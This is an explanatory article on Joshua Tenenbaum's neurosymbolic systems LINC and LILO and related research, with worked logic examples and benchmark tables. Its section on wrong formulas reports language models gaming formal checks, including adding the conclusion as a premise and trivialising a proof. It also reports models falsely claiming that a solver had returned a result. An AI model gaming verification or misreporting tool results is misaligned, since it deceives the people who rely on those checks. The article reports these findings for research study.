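# Joshua Tenenbaum's work joining language models to symbolic solvers and program libraries: LINC, LILO and Ada

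## Why did Tenenbaum and his coauthors join language models to formal tools?

Joshua Tenenbaum is a cognitive scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who builds mathematical models of how people learn and reason. In 2023 he coauthored papers on three AI systems, LINC, LILO and Ada, each of which pairs a language model with software that follows exact rules. LINC answers logic questions in English using a theorem prover. LILO writes short programs and collects their common parts in a reusable library. Ada learns the high-level actions that a planner needs for household and game tasks. Researchers call these hybrid or neurosymbolic systems.

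Junior colleagues led all three projects. *LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023) lists four equal first authors in random order, followed by Armando Solar-Lezama, Tenenbaum and Roger Levy. MIT News' *Natural language boosts LLM performance in coding, planning, and robotics* names Tenenbaum and the computer scientist Jacob Andreas as senior authors on LILO and Ada, and the graduate students Gabriel Grand and Lio Wong as the respective lead authors. Tenenbaum has specialized for some twenty-five years in Bayesian models of cognition, which treat thinking as updating beliefs by the rules of probability. That background explains much of why this group turned to formal tools.

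### A small example

A language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict which words come next. A symbolic solver is a program that derives answers from formal input by fixed rules. Theorem provers, constraint solvers and planners are all symbolic solvers. Formalization, the step between the two, translates ordinary sentences into a language that a solver can read. LINC uses first-order logic, which has names for objects, predicates for their properties and relations, and the quantifiers "all" and "some".

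Take the sentences "Every violinist reads music" and "Ana is a violinist". In first-order logic they become:

- all x. (Violinist(x) → ReadsMusic(x))
- Violinist(Ana)

To work out whether Ana reads music, a prover can put Ana in place of x in the first formula, match the left-hand side with the second formula, and conclude ReadsMusic(Ana). Suppose we add a third sentence, "Ben reads music", and ask whether Ben is a violinist. The prover finds no proof either way, so the answer is "Uncertain".

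The prover has no information about violins beyond these formulas. If the language model had translated the second sentence as Plays(Ana, Violin), nothing would connect it to the predicate Violinist, and the answer about Ana would be "Uncertain" too, although any human reader can see the right answer.

### The argument for dividing the work

One reason to combine the two is that language models have broad knowledge and translate fluently between English and code, which formal systems used to lack. Wong, Grand and colleagues (2023) recount in *From Word Models to World Models* that researchers either wrote the translation rules by hand or trained a translator on labelled sentences from one narrow domain, and that the results were brittle when people phrased things differently.

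Language models are less dependable at long, exact inference. Olausson and colleagues cite work from 2022 and 2023 in which models had trouble with negation, unfamiliar domains and long chains of reasoning. On *modus tollens* (from "if A then B" and "not B", conclude "not A"), larger models did no better than smaller ones. These findings describe the models of that period, so later progress in AI is more likely to weaken this premise than the others.

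Solvers have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. A sound prover is as reliable at the fortieth step of a deduction as at the first, and irrelevant premises do not lead it to a false conclusion. But it needs formal input, and it guarantees only that the conclusion follows from the formulas, not that the formulas match the English. The natural proposal is therefore to have the language model translate and the solver infer.

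LILO and Ada divide the work in the same way but use other formal tools. In LILO, a separate algorithm finds the code that programs have in common. In Ada, the model proposes operators (descriptions of what must be true before an action and what is true after it), and a planner combines them.

The proposal does not quite follow from the premises, because it also requires that formalizing a problem be easier for the language model than reasoning through it. Olausson and colleagues write that this is "not clear", and give that as their reason for comparing the two approaches by experiment.

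Suppose a proof uses *m* premises, each of which the model translates correctly with probability *p*, and reasoning directly in English takes *k* steps, each correct with probability *q*. If errors are independent, the hybrid succeeds with probability *p*^*m* and direct reasoning with probability *q*^*k*. With ten premises and ten steps, *p* = 0.99 and *q* = 0.95 give about 90% for the hybrid and 60% for direct reasoning. Swapping the two values reverses the ranking. So when there are as many premises as steps, the solver's exact inference does not make up for a model that translates less accurately than it reasons. Independence is also too optimistic an assumption for translation. In the violinist example, each formula is reasonable alone, but the proof fails because the two do not use the same predicate.

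### Language as a route into thought

The division also mirrors a theory that human thought and language are distinct systems that interact. Wong and colleagues point to infants, who reason about objects and other people's goals before they can talk, and to brain imaging that finds a language network separate from the areas for other kinds of thought. Michalowski (2026), in *Separating logic and language*, reports a more recent finding by the neuroscientists Evelina Fedorenko and Hope Kean that people with severe language impairments can still do well on logical reasoning tasks. This evidence is about human brains, and an artificial system could work well with a different design.

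Wong and colleagues turn the theory into a computational framework called rational meaning construction. A language model translates each sentence into an expression in a "probabilistic language of thought", and a separate program does inference in that language. Their examples use Church, a language for writing probabilistic programs, as the language of thought. These programs make random choices, so each run produces one possible world and many runs produce a distribution over possible worlds.

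Their main worked example is a tug-of-war tournament. The program gives every player a hidden strength, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 50 and standard deviation 20, and a laziness value between 0 and 1 that sets how often the player slacks off. A friend then reports in ordinary English that Josh beat Lio, then Alex, then the two of them together. Codex, an OpenAI language model for code, translates each report into a "condition" that the simulated worlds must satisfy, and each question into a "query" about those worlds. Church generates worlds at random, discards those that contradict the reports, and computes the answer from 1,000 that remain. It estimates that Gabe, a newcomer, has a 23.9% chance of beating Josh.

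Then Gabe does beat Josh. If the friend adds that Josh tends to slack off, the program lowers its estimate of Gabe's strength, since Josh may not have been trying. If Josh is rarely lazy, the estimate goes up. Classical first-order logic cannot revise conclusions this way, because a new premise never cancels a conclusion that already follows from the old ones. A prover also cannot express that Gabe is *probably* weaker. This is why Tenenbaum's group mostly works with probabilistic programs, and LINC, with its purely deductive prover, is something of an exception.

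Wong and colleagues chose the examples as clear demonstrations rather than tests, and the tug-of-war program was in place before the conversation began. The translation also loses some meaning. For example, it omits the hint in "even working as a team, Lio and Alex still could not beat Josh" that Lio and Alex cooperated well.

The paper also criticises the practice of attaching calculators, logic engines, planners and other tools to language models one at a time. It calls this a "menagerie" with no account of how it would scale to thought in general. The criticism seems to apply to LINC too, which came out the same year, involved laboratories at two of the same institutions, and attaches one logic engine to a language model.

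### Building the model on demand

The tug-of-war example leaves open who writes the program that describes the situation. If a person has to, much of the old hand-engineering remains. Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025) try to remove it in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*. They hypothesize that people build a small model for the situation at hand, with only the variables that seem relevant, and reason coherently inside it, rather than carrying one giant model of the world in their heads. Tenenbaum is one of two senior authors; the other, Tyler Brooke-Wilson, proposed the idea in a doctoral dissertation.

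The system works in stages:

- A language model turns the observations and questions into code expressions, some of which refer to functions that do not exist yet.
- It writes out relevant background knowledge in English ("stronger athletes tend to row faster") and a graph of which variables depend on which.
- It writes a complete probabilistic program that defines the missing functions.
- A general inference algorithm runs the program and returns a distribution over answers.

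In the first two stages, the language model also scores several candidates, and the system passes only the best one to the next stage. For the full program, the system uses a cruder test and takes the first candidate that runs and returns results.

To compare the system with people, the researchers wrote short stories about tug-of-war, canoe racing and biathlon. Participants judged the athletes' strength, their effort or shooting accuracy in particular matches, and the likely results of new matches. In the first experiment, 78 participants read stories that explained how the variables interact. In the second, 80 participants had to work this out themselves. In the third, 20 participants judged stories that included remarks made up by other participants, such as that an athlete had pulled a shoulder muscle or taken an energy drink.

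Overall, the system's answers were closer to human judgments than those of the same language model, Llama-3.1-70B, working alone, whether the model answered directly or wrote out its reasoning first (chain of thought). The gap was widest in the third experiment, where new variables kept appearing. In biathlon, the system and the model alone did about equally well.

The result gives the hybrid idea limited support. The experiments measure resemblance to people, not correctness. The human data were noisy, and the comparison left out the reasoning models of the time, which the researchers expected to do better on these tasks and to write better programs inside the hybrid. The system also still needed some hand-engineering. It could not handle remarks like "Kai was fast until he rolled his ankle in match 4" until the researchers gave it an example of how to represent the order of events.

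### What Tenenbaum says about language models

Tenenbaum explains his own view most fully in *Language Is Not All You Need* (2026), an essay based on an August 2025 conference talk. He doubts that scaling up data and computing power is the best route to human-like intelligence, though he also calls it "a bet worth pursuing". His main complaint is that language models' abilities are uneven. He gives the example of GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model released in December 2025, which got a perfect score on the AIME, a hard American mathematics contest, but less than 75% on a contest for third and fourth graders.

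In an earlier talk, Tenenbaum illustrated the point with a distorted image of the word "uncertainty". The audience read it easily, but an AI system read it as "CAPTCHA" and reported high confidence. According to MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences' *What children can teach us about building better AI*, Tenenbaum said that "today's AI can start very dumb and become very smart," whereas human learning builds on intelligence that is there from the start. As a remedy, Tenenbaum described "a new computing stack" that blends neural networks with symbolic reasoning and probabilistic inference.

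These examples come from particular models, and newer ones may well pass the same tests. But Tenenbaum also makes a more basic objection in the essay, calling it backward to treat language as the source of thinking and everything else as a tool for the language model. Tenenbaum proposes starting with a system for rational inference and adding language as a tool. A much smaller language model could then suffice, since it would only have to understand the language and not do the reasoning. Tenenbaum credits Wong with originating rational meaning construction and Brooke-Wilson with originating on-demand model synthesis.

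### Two extensions of the argument

Tenenbaum is also the last of seventeen authors on a position paper about AI safety. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want AI systems to come with a quantitative safety guarantee. A verifier would show that a system meets a formal safety specification, relative to a mathematical model of the world. Among other things, they suggest that language models could write this world model as a probabilistic program, which human experts could then inspect.

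As in LINC, the guarantee is only as good as the formal description underneath it, but here the stakes are higher. Dalrymple and colleagues show that if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a proof that covers *n* steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^*n*. For an error rate of one in a thousand and a thousand steps, the bound is only about 37%.

In September 2026, Tenenbaum and his coauthors used the language model differently in *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues, 2026). The model guesses a hidden rule from a few examples, and each guess consists of an English description and a Python program. Bayesian updating then favours guesses with short descriptions whose programs fit the data. On 250 list-processing rules, with only five proposals at a time, the system predicted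 human accuracy far better than an earlier symbolic method that searched up to 500,000 programs.

This makes the hybrid less dependent on getting the formalization right the first time. A bad program fails on the examples and loses weight, whereas LINC has no such data for checking a formula that is well-formed but wrong. Piriyakulkij and colleagues used GPT-4 and chose not to use models trained to reason, partly because they wanted many plausible guesses rather than one best answer. They consider it an open question whether future language models could learn to imitate sound inference on their own, which would remove much of the need for a separate inference program.

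## How does LINC use a theorem prover, and are its answers more reliable?

LINC (Logical Inference via Neurosymbolic Computation) takes premises and a conclusion in English and answers True if the conclusion follows, False if its opposite follows, and Uncertain otherwise. Its solver is Prover9, an established theorem prover for first-order logic.

### From English to a verdict

The language model gets eight worked examples, then writes a formula for each premise and for the conclusion. Prover9 reads the formulas and returns one of the three answers, or an error message if a formula is malformed. Because a language model's output varies between runs, LINC collects ten translations and takes the most common answer. Olausson and colleagues found that this voting made LINC more accurate but did not help chain of thought. LINC's improvement was larger with weaker models, which write more malformed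 formulas.

One of their examples shows what can go wrong. Three of its premises matter here:

- Someone who reads a book gains knowledge: all x. all y. (Person(x) & Reads(x, y) & Book(y) → Gains(x, Knowledge))
- Anyone who gains knowledge becomes smarter: all x. (Gains(x, Knowledge) → Smarter(x))
- Harry read the book *Walden*: Reads(Harry, Walden)

The conclusion is that Harry is smarter than before, written as Smarter(Harry). Most readers would call this true, and the answer key marks it true, but Prover9 returns Uncertain.

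To use the first formula, the prover has to substitute Harry for x and Walden for y. It then needs three facts: Person(Harry), Reads(Harry, Walden) and Book(Walden). GPT-4's translation includes only Reads(Harry, Walden). The English text calls *Walden* a book, but the translation leaves this out. The problem never states that Harry is a person, because that is too obvious to mention. With both missing facts added, the prover can show in two steps that Harry gains knowledge and therefore becomes smarter.

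Prover9 made no mistake here, since Smarter(Harry) does not follow from the formulas it received. LINC's guarantee covers the step from formulas to answer, but not the translation of sentences into formulas.

Two similar systems appeared at about the same time. Logic-LM sends the solver's error messages back to the model so it can repair its formulas, and SatLM also handles arithmetic. The survey *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (Yang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) lists Logic-LM and LINC among the earlier attempts to let a solver take over reasoning steps from a language model.

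### The 2023 tests

Olausson and colleagues tested LINC on two sets of problems, FOLIO and ProofWriter. Experts wrote the FOLIO problems, which cover many topics in fairly natural English. The researchers removed 22 faulty ones and kept 182. ProofWriter's sentences are short and computer-generated ("The cow is blue"), but its problems have 18.8 premises on average, compared with 5.3 in FOLIO. The researchers drew 360 problems from ProofWriter, with equal numbers for each answer and for each proof length from zero to five steps.

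Accuracy on FOLIO was as follows:

| Language model | Chain of thought | LINC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| StarCoder+ | 41.8% | 56.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 54.9% | 62.6% |
| GPT-4 | 75.3% | 72.5% |

The prover helped weaker models more. With GPT-4, LINC did slightly worse than chain of thought, though the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.58). On ProofWriter, LINC was clearly better, scoring 96.4% with GPT-3.5 and 98.3% with GPT-4, which was 26 points above GPT-4 with chain of thought. Even StarCoder+, an open model with 15.5 billion parameters, beat GPT-4's chain of thought by 10 points when it used the prover.

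To test whether writing formulas is enough to help a model think clearly, the researchers ran a condition called Scratchpad, in which the model writes the formulas and then gives the answer itself, without Prover9. Scratchpad brought no apparent benefit over answering directly, so LINC's improvement came from the prover. With StarCoder+ on FOLIO, Scratchpad did no better than always giving the most common answer, Uncertain.

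With LINC, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 stayed close to perfect on proofs of up to five steps, the longest in the set. With chain of thought, GPT-3.5 solved some one-step problems but fell to chance level, one in three, on longer proofs, while GPT-4 also declined but stayed above chance. StarCoder+ with LINC lost some accuracy on longer problems, probably because it had trouble translating them.

All of these scores belong to models from 2023. The kinds of mistake that the two methods made have aged better.

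### Different methods, different mistakes

GPT-4 did about equally well on FOLIO with and without the prover, which makes it a good case for comparing errors. When LINC answered True or False, it was right 93% of the time (its precision), compared with 81% for chain of thought. But it identified only 60% of the conclusions that were true or false (its recall), compared with 75% for chain of thought. LINC answered Uncertain on 57% of the problems, far more often than it should have.

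The published percentages imply that about 60% of LINC's Uncertain answers were correct, compared with about 67% for chain of thought. So LINC was more reliable than chain of thought when it gave a definite answer, but probably less reliable when it answered Uncertain. Most translation errors lead to Uncertain because losing a fact usually breaks a proof and rarely creates a false one.

Olausson and colleagues describe three main ways in which LINC fails, all of them in translation:

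- The formulas omit something that the English takes for granted, as with Harry.
- The formulas record a fact in a form that the prover cannot take apart. GPT-4 packed the description of Heinrich Schmidt into a single predicate, NaziGermanPolitician, and the prover then had no way to show that Schmidt was German.
- A formula is malformed. This happened in 13% of GPT-4's outputs, 24% of GPT-3.5's and 38% of StarCoder+'s. The usual slip was to use one symbol in two roles, for example Summer as a property of a date and also as a thing that Alex loves.

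Chain of thought goes wrong in the reasoning itself:

- The answer does not match the reasoning. GPT-4 noted that nothing in the premises suggested platypuses were reptiles, and then answered False instead of Uncertain.
- The model draws an invalid inference. Students with an F1 visa must apply for permission to work, and Mike must apply for permission to work, so GPT-4 concluded that Mike has an F1 visa.
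- The model does not find the proof. One problem asks whether a Greyhound is a Boeing 707. If it were, it would be a plane, and therefore empty, and therefore unable to carry passengers. That would mean Greyhound is not an airline, in which case there are no Greyhound planes, a contradiction. None of GPT-4's ten attempts began with the right step.

LINC and chain of thought have different weaknesses, so they often get different problems wrong. Of the 182 problems, at least one method missed 74, but both missed only 21, and 16 of those 21 were ambiguous or had errors in the dataset. Always picking the method that was right would have solved 161 problems, or 88%. We calculated that figure from the published counts, and it is an upper limit because in practice one would not know which method was right. A practical rule might be to accept LINC's True and False answers and use chain of thought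 for the rest.

### Where a solver helps

Later experiments clarify which problems suit this approach. *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (He and Wang, 2025) tested GPT-4o on Zebra puzzles, where a list of clues determines who lives in which house, with which pet and so on. A puzzle with five houses and five features has about 25 billion possible arrangements. GPT-4o solved 28.2% of the puzzles using chain of thought and 71.7% when it instead translated the clues into Python for a constraint solver.

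On EntailmentBank, a collection of science questions in ordinary language, the result was reversed. GPT-4o scored 81.8% with chain of thought and 27.4% when it translated the problems into Prolog, a logic programming language. The sentences are harder to formalize, and the arguments rely on unstated rules, as in the Harry example.

He and Wang conclude that solvers help when a problem leaves little unsaid but requires a lot of search. But the contrast is probably exaggerated, because the 71.7% came from a prompt with a worked example of a good translation, while the EntailmentBank prompt had none. Without an example, GPT-4o with Prolog solved only 28.9% of the Zebra puzzles, about the same as chain of thought.

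Another study suggests that accuracy depends heavily on the translation. *Draft-and-Prune* (Ni, Liang and colleagues, 2026) lists LINC with GPT-4o at 99.5% on ProofWriter but only 44.7% on AR-LSAT, a set of analytical reasoning questions from the American law school admission test. On AR-LSAT, chain of thought scores 36.1%, and the paper's own method, which uses the same language model and a solver, scores 78.0%. This method drafts several plans in English for encoding the question and writes a program from each. It discards any program for which the solver finds no acceptable option or more than one, then takes a vote among the rest.

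This filter works because an exam question has exactly one right option, which often makes a bad translation detectable. LINC can't detect a missing fact this way, because Uncertain is a legitimate answer.

### Newer models

The case for a solver depends on how well a model reasons without one, and GPT-4o is old by now. Recent models do well on at least some elementary logic problems, though Skaisgiris and Pammer (2026), who built another solver-based system for Zebra puzzles, write in *From Natural Language to Exact Cover* that language models alone still struggle with such problems.

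Sun and Meel (2026), in *SAT-RL*, used SAT-Bench, a set of logic puzzles about whether a list of constraints can all hold at once. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 93.0% and GPT-5.6 Luna 92.0%. They then trained Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller open model, to write programs for symbolic solvers, first on 1,260 worked solutions and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards good attempts. The trained model scored 97.2%. A version trained to use tools in general, without particular encouragement to use solvers, scored 83.5%.

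A small model with a solver can beat much stronger models on the kind of puzzle it was trained on, but this advantage did not fully carry over to new puzzles. On 1,901 problems from another collection, the trained model scored 59.9%, up from 33.9% before training but below Claude Sonnet 5's 72.5%.

Sun and Meel rewarded the model during training for both the right answer and the right formula. SAT-Bench generates each puzzle from a formula, so they could check whether the model's formula was logically equivalent to the original. When they removed the reward for the formula, accuracy fell to 91.2%, but only 80.6% of the formulas were equivalent to the original. On roughly a tenth of the puzzles, then, the model must have reached the right answer without the right formula.

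In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) come closer to repeating the LINC experiment. They gave GPT-5 203 FOLIO problems and had it write both the formulas and the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Accuracy was 85.3%, about 13 points above LINC with GPT-4. Precision on True and False answers was 93.8%, almost the same as LINC's in 2023. The gain seems to have come mostly from recall, which is about 80% when calculated from their figures.

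The two sets of problems are not identical, and Kim and colleagues did not test GPT-5 with plain chain of thought. Their study therefore shows that newer models translate better, but it does not show whether the formal step still makes the answers more accurate.

### Wrong formulas that give the right answer

Parsers and provers automatically catch malformed formulas, but *Improving Symbolic Translation of Language Models for Logical Reasoning* (2026) points out that they miss well-formed formulas that mean the wrong thing. Researchers therefore usually judge translations by whether the final answer is right. This is a weak test. When the correct answer is Uncertain, for example, LINC can omit half the premises from its translation and still be marked correct.

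Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, measured how often an incorrect encoding produces the same solver verdict as a correct one. They took 950 formal encodings that language models had written for 197 problems and compared each with a reference version, using the solver Z3 to check whether either one could be true while the other was false. In 260 cases, the encoding was not equivalent to the reference but produced the same verdict. For example, a model might write "less than" instead of "greater than", and the solver would still report that the constraints can be satisfied.

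By construction, the verdict alone cannot distinguish these encodings from good ones. Singh and colleagues score each detection method on a scale where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. Agreement among five samples, which resembles LINC's voting, scored 0.863. A language model they trained to read the problem and the encoding together scored 0.961. Olausson and colleagues had suggested having the model translate the formulas back into English and compare the result with the original. A check of this kind scored only 0.578 on a smaller set of 488 encodings.

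A formula can differ from the reference without being wrong, though. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) give the example "Every student passed some exam" in *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization*. One formula can treat passing as a relation between a student and an exam, while another can use a single predicate, PassedSomeExam. Both are acceptable for this sentence alone, but the second is useless for answering a later question about which exam Maria passed. Whether a formula is good enough depends on the rest of the problem, and a system that translates one sentence at a time can easily miss this.

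Kim and colleagues found a particularly awkward case in FOLIO. A premise states that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most at the last summer Olympics. A careful proof needs a rule that whoever wins the most medals in the host city wins the most at the Games held there. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, instead translated the premise as if it already stated the conclusion. This made the proof trivial, but it was still valid and gave the expected answer. A second language model reviewed the translation and did not flag the error.

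In a version of the experiment where the model had to commit to its formulas before proving the conclusion, GPT-5 translated the same premise faithfully but could not complete the proof. It added the conclusion to the list of premises, though it still answered Uncertain. Over three runs of all the problems in the study, GPT-5 added premises 107 times, and in more than half of these cases it added the conclusion itself. Prover9 cannot add premises, so LINC avoids this error, but it has no protection against DeepSeek-R1's error.

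Such errors were much rarer when a single model did everything in one go. Kim and colleagues looked at 124 wrong True or False answers from these runs and judged the formulas faithful in 95 of them. They found no sign that the models systematically distorted formulas to make a proof succeed.

*Know Your Limits* (2026) describes similar problems in a test of legal reasoning, where some translations contained invented assumptions about harm or about which obligations outlast a contract. Some models also claimed that the solver had given a definite result when they had not run it, and its actual answer was "Neutral". LINC avoids this second problem because ordinary software, not the language model, passes the formulas to Prover9 and reads the answer.

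### Finding a proof and checking one

AI systems that prove mathematical theorems often divide the work differently from LINC. LINC leaves the hard reasoning, the search for a proof, to Prover9. With Lean, the language model can find the proof itself. It can try any approach, because Lean checks every step and rejects invalid proofs.

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but someone still has to check that the statement expresses the intended theorem. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) tested systems that translate mathematical statements from English into Lean. Seven of them produced 145 translations that the evaluation rejected, and a closer review confirmed translation errors in 132. Many of these errors were blatant, such as statements that are true regardless of the mathematics, or contradictory assumptions, from which anything can be proved.

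The check is easier in mathematics than in LINC's setting. A proof may run to thousands of lines, but a mathematician can learn what it proves by reading only the statement and the definitions behind it, many of which come from a shared library that others have already examined. LINC creates new predicates for every problem, so a person would have to compare every premise with its formula to get the same assurance, and answering the question by hand might be quicker.

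## How does LILO turn solved programs into a reusable library?

Grand, Wong and colleagues (2023) present LILO (Library Induction from Language Observations), which turns the code its programs have in common into named functions. It keeps these functions for later tasks, whereas LINC keeps nothing from one problem to the next.

### Short programs and small libraries

Program synthesis from examples means finding a program that turns each given input into the right output. If the examples are "cat" → "cst" and "dog" → "dsg", the program "replace every vowel with s" fits both. A lookup table that lists the two words with their outputs also fits, but it has no output for "pin". Since the examples alone don't determine which program is better, synthesis systems usually choose the shortest one that fits.

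Grand and colleagues write this preference as a sum of two terms:

- log p(examples | program), which is zero if the program gets every example right and minus infinity otherwise
- log p(program | library), which adds up the log probabilities of the functions in the program

Every function has a probability of at most 1, so adding functions to a program generally lowers the second term, and long programs score worse than short ones.

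A program's length depends on which functions are available, so library learning searches for a library as well as programs. It adds up the scores for all the tasks, plus a third term, log p(library | starting library), that penalizes large libraries. Without this penalty, a system could store every solution as its own function. Each program would then be one symbol long, and the library would not help with new tasks.

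LILO's predecessor DreamCoder (2021), by Kevin Ellis, Tenenbaum and others, builds a library by alternating between two steps. It searches for programs using the current library, then adds their common parts to the library, which makes the next search easier. DreamCoder can learn from a handful of examples, but it needed more than two CPU-months (one processor running for two months) to learn a single domain. It spent much of that time rediscovering things that any programmer knows. To find the concept of a vowel, for example, a search that starts from single letters has 26^5, or about 12 million, ways to join five letters with "or".

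DreamCoder's functions were also hard to read because they are written in lambda calculus, a minimal notation in which functions have no names. Robert Hawkins of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, who did not work on LILO, told MIT News that earlier methods tend to produce "opaque 'lambda salads,' big piles of hard-to-interpret functions". He saw combining language models with symbolic search and compression as a promising solution.

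### LILO's loop

LILO keeps DreamCoder's alternation but brings in a language model at two points. Each round has four steps:

1. A language model proposes programs. Its prompt lists the library's functions, shows some solved tasks with their solutions, and ends with an English description of the new task. The experiments used Codex, which wrote up to 16 candidates per task, and ordinary software checked whether each one worked.
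2. Enumerative search looks for more solutions. A small neural network estimates which functions a task is likely to need, so that the search can try the likeliest programs first.
3. Stitch, a compression program, finds the pieces of code that would shorten the collected solutions most and turns them into functions.
4. A language model reads examples of each new function in use and writes a name and a short description for it. Grand and colleagues call this step AutoDoc.

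In the string-editing tasks, many solutions contained this expression for a vowel:

(or 'a' (or 'e' (or 'i' (or 'o' 'u'))))

The expression has nine symbols (four "or"s and five letters), so writing it out ten times takes 90. If Stitch stores it once as a function, the definition takes nine symbols and each use takes one, for a total of 19. The function already saves space at two uses (11 symbols instead of 18), but with a single use it makes the total longer (10 instead of 9). This count is simplified because it weights all symbols equally, while the actual objective gives different functions different probabilities.

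Stitch called the new function fn_42, and AutoDoc renamed it vowel_regex. Later functions build on it. One uses "not vowel_regex" to match consonants, and AutoDoc named it replace_consonant_with_substring.

Stitch is 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than DreamCoder's compression step and usually finishes in seconds. LILO can therefore discard its learned library after every round and build a new one from all the solutions so far, so it can drop poor early choices.

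AutoDoc is less dependable. In the graphics tasks, it named two polygon-drawing functions after their inner workings (a loop of moves and turns) without mentioning polygons. It also described a constant length as doubling. As in LINC, the errors occur where the language model interprets something. Stitch's rewriting doesn't change what a program does, but a wrong description can mislead human readers and the language model in the next round.

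### Where did the improvement come from?

Grand and colleagues tested LILO on string editing, answering questions about scenes of simple objects, and turtle graphics, in which a program steers a pen around a page. The table gives the percentage of test tasks solved, averaged over three runs. The version of DreamCoder here also used the English descriptions, and Stitch for compression.

| System | String editing | Scene questions | Turtle graphics |
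| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DreamCoder | 43.9 | 94.5 | 28.5 |
| Language model alone | 76.1 | 88.7 | 32.1 |
| Language model with search, no library | 76.6 | 96.4 | 37.8 |
| LILO without search or names | 53.2 | 85.8 | 21.0 |
| LILO without search | 62.9 | 88.0 | 21.0 |
| LILO | 77.1 | 96.8 | 49.0 |

LILO has the highest average in all three domains, and it beats DreamCoder by a wide margin on two of them. But the language model with search is a better comparison for judging the library, because it finds programs in the same two ways as LILO. LILO beats that system by 0.5 points on string editing, 0.3 on scene questions and 11.1 on graphics.

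Even the graphics result is unreliable, with a standard deviation of 22 points across three runs. LILO's best run solved 73.9% of the tasks, which means the other two averaged about 36.5%, slightly below the language model with search. LILO's higher average therefore depends entirely on its best run.

Without search, this language model did worse with LILO's library of named functions than with no library in all three domains, though by less than one point on scene questions. Unnamed functions hurt most, lowering scores by 22.9 points on string editing, 2.9 on scene questions and 11.1 on graphics. (The paper's text gives 30.6 for string editing, but that compares the best runs rather than the averages.) Grand and colleagues suspect that compression worked like code obfuscation, because once Stitch had rewritten the solved examples using labels like fn_42, the model could no longer infer from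 the prompt what those examples did. Adding names recovered 9.7 points on string editing and 2.3 on scene questions, but nothing on graphics.

Grand and colleagues have stronger evidence from a second experiment. They froze each system's final library and ran enumerative search with it under a fixed time limit, without a language model or English descriptions. For systems that had not learned a library, they built one by running Stitch on the systems' solutions.

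| Library given to the search | String editing | Scene questions | Turtle graphics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting functions only | 22.0 | 29.1 | 0.9 |
| DreamCoder's | 41.6 | 91.6 | 30.6 |
| From the language model with search | 55.7 | 89.0 | 27.6 |
| LILO's | 64.3 | 92.6 | 41.1 |

With LILO's library, the search scored 42.3, 63.4 and 40.2 points higher than with the starting functions alone. (The paper's text gives 43.24 for graphics, apparently a misprint for 40.24.) LILO's library also beat the libraries that Stitch extracted afterwards from the language model's solutions, by 4 to 14 points, which suggests that building the library during learning helps. There were only three runs, so I would not put much weight on the exact differences, but the gains over the starting functions are far too large to be chance.

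This shows that LILO's libraries are very useful for a symbolic search program, but not that they are useful for a language model, which most people now use to write code.

### Do systems reuse what they store?

Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024) found in *Library Learning Doesn't* that systems in this family often don't use their libraries much. They examined two systems for mathematics, LEGO-Prover and TroVE, but did not test LILO.

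LEGO-Prover stores lemmas, small proved results that might help with later proofs. It learned over 20,000 of them, but exactly one appeared word for word in two solutions. TroVE stores Python functions. Across 3,201 test questions, it learned 15 functions and reused two of them, in a total of three correct solutions. When researchers turned off reuse but kept the number of attempts the same, TroVE scored higher on three of the four topics they tried. They attribute the two systems' reported gains mainly to correcting failed attempts and voting among several answers.

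The same researchers then tested whether LEGO-Prover's advantage holds when the methods compared use equal computation. In *LLM Library Learning Fails* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2025), LEGO-Prover with GPT-4o proved 29.3% of a sample of theorems, compared with 23.1% for a simpler method without a library, but each of its attempts used about six times as much computation. With equal computation, LEGO-Prover's score fell to 23.8%, and the remaining difference could be due to chance.

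The first criticism applies less to LILO. Stitch looks for code that solutions already share, and adding a function with only one use would usually make the total code longer. In LEGO-Prover and TroVE, a language model writes lemmas or functions that might be useful later. LILO's tasks also come from narrow domains with a lot of repeated structure, whereas Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspect that their mathematics questions were too varied for much reuse. The second criticism, that a gain may come from something other than the library, does apply to LILO, because nearly all of its advantage over the plain language model on scene questions came from the search.

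### From small programs to real code

LILO's programs are a line or two long and written in special-purpose languages. In *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design*, Kovačič, Lee and colleagues (2025), including DreamCoder's lead author, Ellis, applied the idea of compression to Python. Their system, Librarian, uses a language model to propose several ways to rewrite a group of programs around shared functions. It drops any proposal that fails tests the original programs passed. It then picks the remaining proposal with the shortest description length, which here means the code to which a second language model assigns the highest probability.

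On solutions to programming contests, Librarian cut the description length by 47%, and the share of tests passed rose by 6.3 points to 90.7%. About 38% of its functions were used only once. Its libraries also helped with new problems. GPT-3.5 solved 69.9% of a set of turtle graphics tasks with them, compared with 49.3% using libraries from an earlier method. But Kovačič and colleagues describe the turtle graphics tasks as very simple, and the coding agents of 2025 did badly when asked to refactor whole repositories in the same way. In the examples the paper lists, the refactored code had a description length 1.2 to 9.1 times that of the original. Claude Code sometimes wrote a library, imported it, and then wrote the same code again instead of calling it.

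Agents have since become much better at designing libraries. In *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?*, Orlanski, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents write 15 libraries from specifications, then had three weaker models use them to write 242 programs. On a score combining correctness and simplicity, Claude Opus 5.5's libraries got 48.9, compared with 46.6 for established human-written libraries and 34.4 when the weaker models had no library.

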